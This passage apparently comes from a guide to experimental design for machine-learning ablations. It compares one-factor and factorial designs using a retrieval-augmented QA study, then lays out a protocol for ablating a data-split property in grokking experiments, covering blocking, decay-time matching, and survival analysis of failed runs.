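Some systems come close to having no interactions. Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, tested a program that searches documents and has a language model answer questions from them. The program had four optional features, and Chong ran all 16 combinations on 24 questions with two models. A language model scored 759 answers on a scale of 1 to 5. The most useful feature checked each answer for missing points and searched again if necessary. Only one of the 11 interactions had a confidence interval that excluded zero, and it was between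 this check and a search guided by the table of contents. The check added 0.51 points without the guided search and 0.27 with it. Chong reports half the difference, −0.12, and treats it as only suggestive, because chance alone could produce one such result in eleven.

The average scores of the combinations show what a one-factor study would have found.

| Feature | Added to the plain system | Removed from the full system | Average over all combinations |
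|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | +0.71 | +0.24 | +0.39 |
| Table-of-contents search | +0.30 | +0.05 | +0.18 |
| Splitting the question into parts | +0.19 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Adding neighbouring passages | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Adding features one at a time gives the same ranking as the full factorial with about a quarter of the conditions. Removing them one at a time gives the completeness check and question splitting almost equal effects. Each one-factor difference has a standard error of about 0.14, so noise could account for much of the disagreement. The one-factor gains predict a score of 4.82 for the full system, which scored 4.35, but the standard error of that gap is nearly 0.4. Although the features' effects were nearly additive, they depended strongly on the type of question. The completeness check helped much more on questions that required complete answers.

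A one-factor sweep is also useful before a factorial design. Its 12 runs can show which learning rates make training diverge and which weight decays prevent fitting, so the larger design doesn't waste half its runs on networks that never learn.

### A protocol for ablating one property of the task

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* found that networks failed to grok when a symmetric split kept swapped pairs together, but it tested this split only with half the data and zero weight decay. The split is a good candidate for an ablation that also varies those two settings. The same design would work for other properties of the task, such as label noise.

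The experimenter first crosses the property with a coarse grid of training settings. Here the grid could combine two splits (random and symmetric), data fractions of 0.5 and 0.75, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01, and weight decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, all with AdamW. That makes 24 combinations, or 120 runs with five seeds. These data fractions are useful because a symmetric split at 0.75 covers about 75% of the unordered pairs, the same as a random split at 0.5. If only that coverage matters, the two conditions should give similar results. A few extra runs at zero weight decay, with a fixed number of updates, would connect the results to the original experiment.

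Each seed should supply the same starting weights to all 24 combinations, and the smaller training set should be part of the larger one. Krishnamachari calls this blocking, and also recommends running the combinations in random order so that changes in the equipment don't coincide with changes in a setting. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used one type of processor for the reference setting in its learning-rate sweep and another for the rest, so hardware and learning rate changed together. In the analysis, each trained network counts as one observation, however many held-out questions it answers.

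Every run should reach the same decay time, corrected for momentum if the decay is coupled, and a minimum number of updates. With a decay time of 20 and a minimum of 10,000 updates, the 120 runs take about 6.5 million updates in total. Giving every run the 200,000 updates that the slowest one needs would take 24 million. Matching decay times doesn't guarantee that each network has had enough training, because the property itself may change how much decay a network needs, and that change is one of the effects to measure.

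The experimenter can't tell from accuracy alone why the property matters, so they should also record when the network fits its training set, how many frequencies it uses, how pure they are, and the absolute size of the Fourier and non-Fourier parts of its output. Under the symmetric split, weak Fourier structure and slingshots (the cycles of loss spikes) both appeared without generalisation, so either one alone could be mistaken for progress. Measuring at fitting, at grokking and at fixed decay times in between lets the experimenter compare these networks with ones that never grok. Krishnamachari advises choosing one primary measure before the experiment, so that the result doesn't depend on which measure looks best.

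Failed runs stay in the analysis as censored data, as 59 of them did in Kataria's survival model: each counts as a grokking time beyond the point where training stopped. In a Weibull model of this kind, the chance that a run has not yet grokked at time t is

exp(−(t/a)^k)

where a depends on the settings and k on how the times vary. A successful run tells the model when it grokked, and a failed one contributes this probability at its last update. With Kataria's k of 1.4, 37% of runs would remain at t = a and 7% at t = 2a. Diverged runs need their own category because more training wouldn't rescue them, and so do runs that never fitted their examples.

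Discarding failed runs can leave much of a design without usable comparisons. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* tested 25 combinations of modulus and learning rate with four seeds each and excluded censored times from its averages. Only six combinations gave a usable comparison. Four of these were at the same learning rate, and none were at the lowest or highest. The paper therefore does not claim that its result holds across the whole range.

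The analysis should estimate the effect of the split in each of the 12 combinations of settings, on a stated scale, before averaging, because an average would mislead if the effect reverses between combinations. If the symmetric networks still fail at a decay time of 20, the experimenter should continue training a few of them to a decay time of 100 or more to check whether they are only slower.
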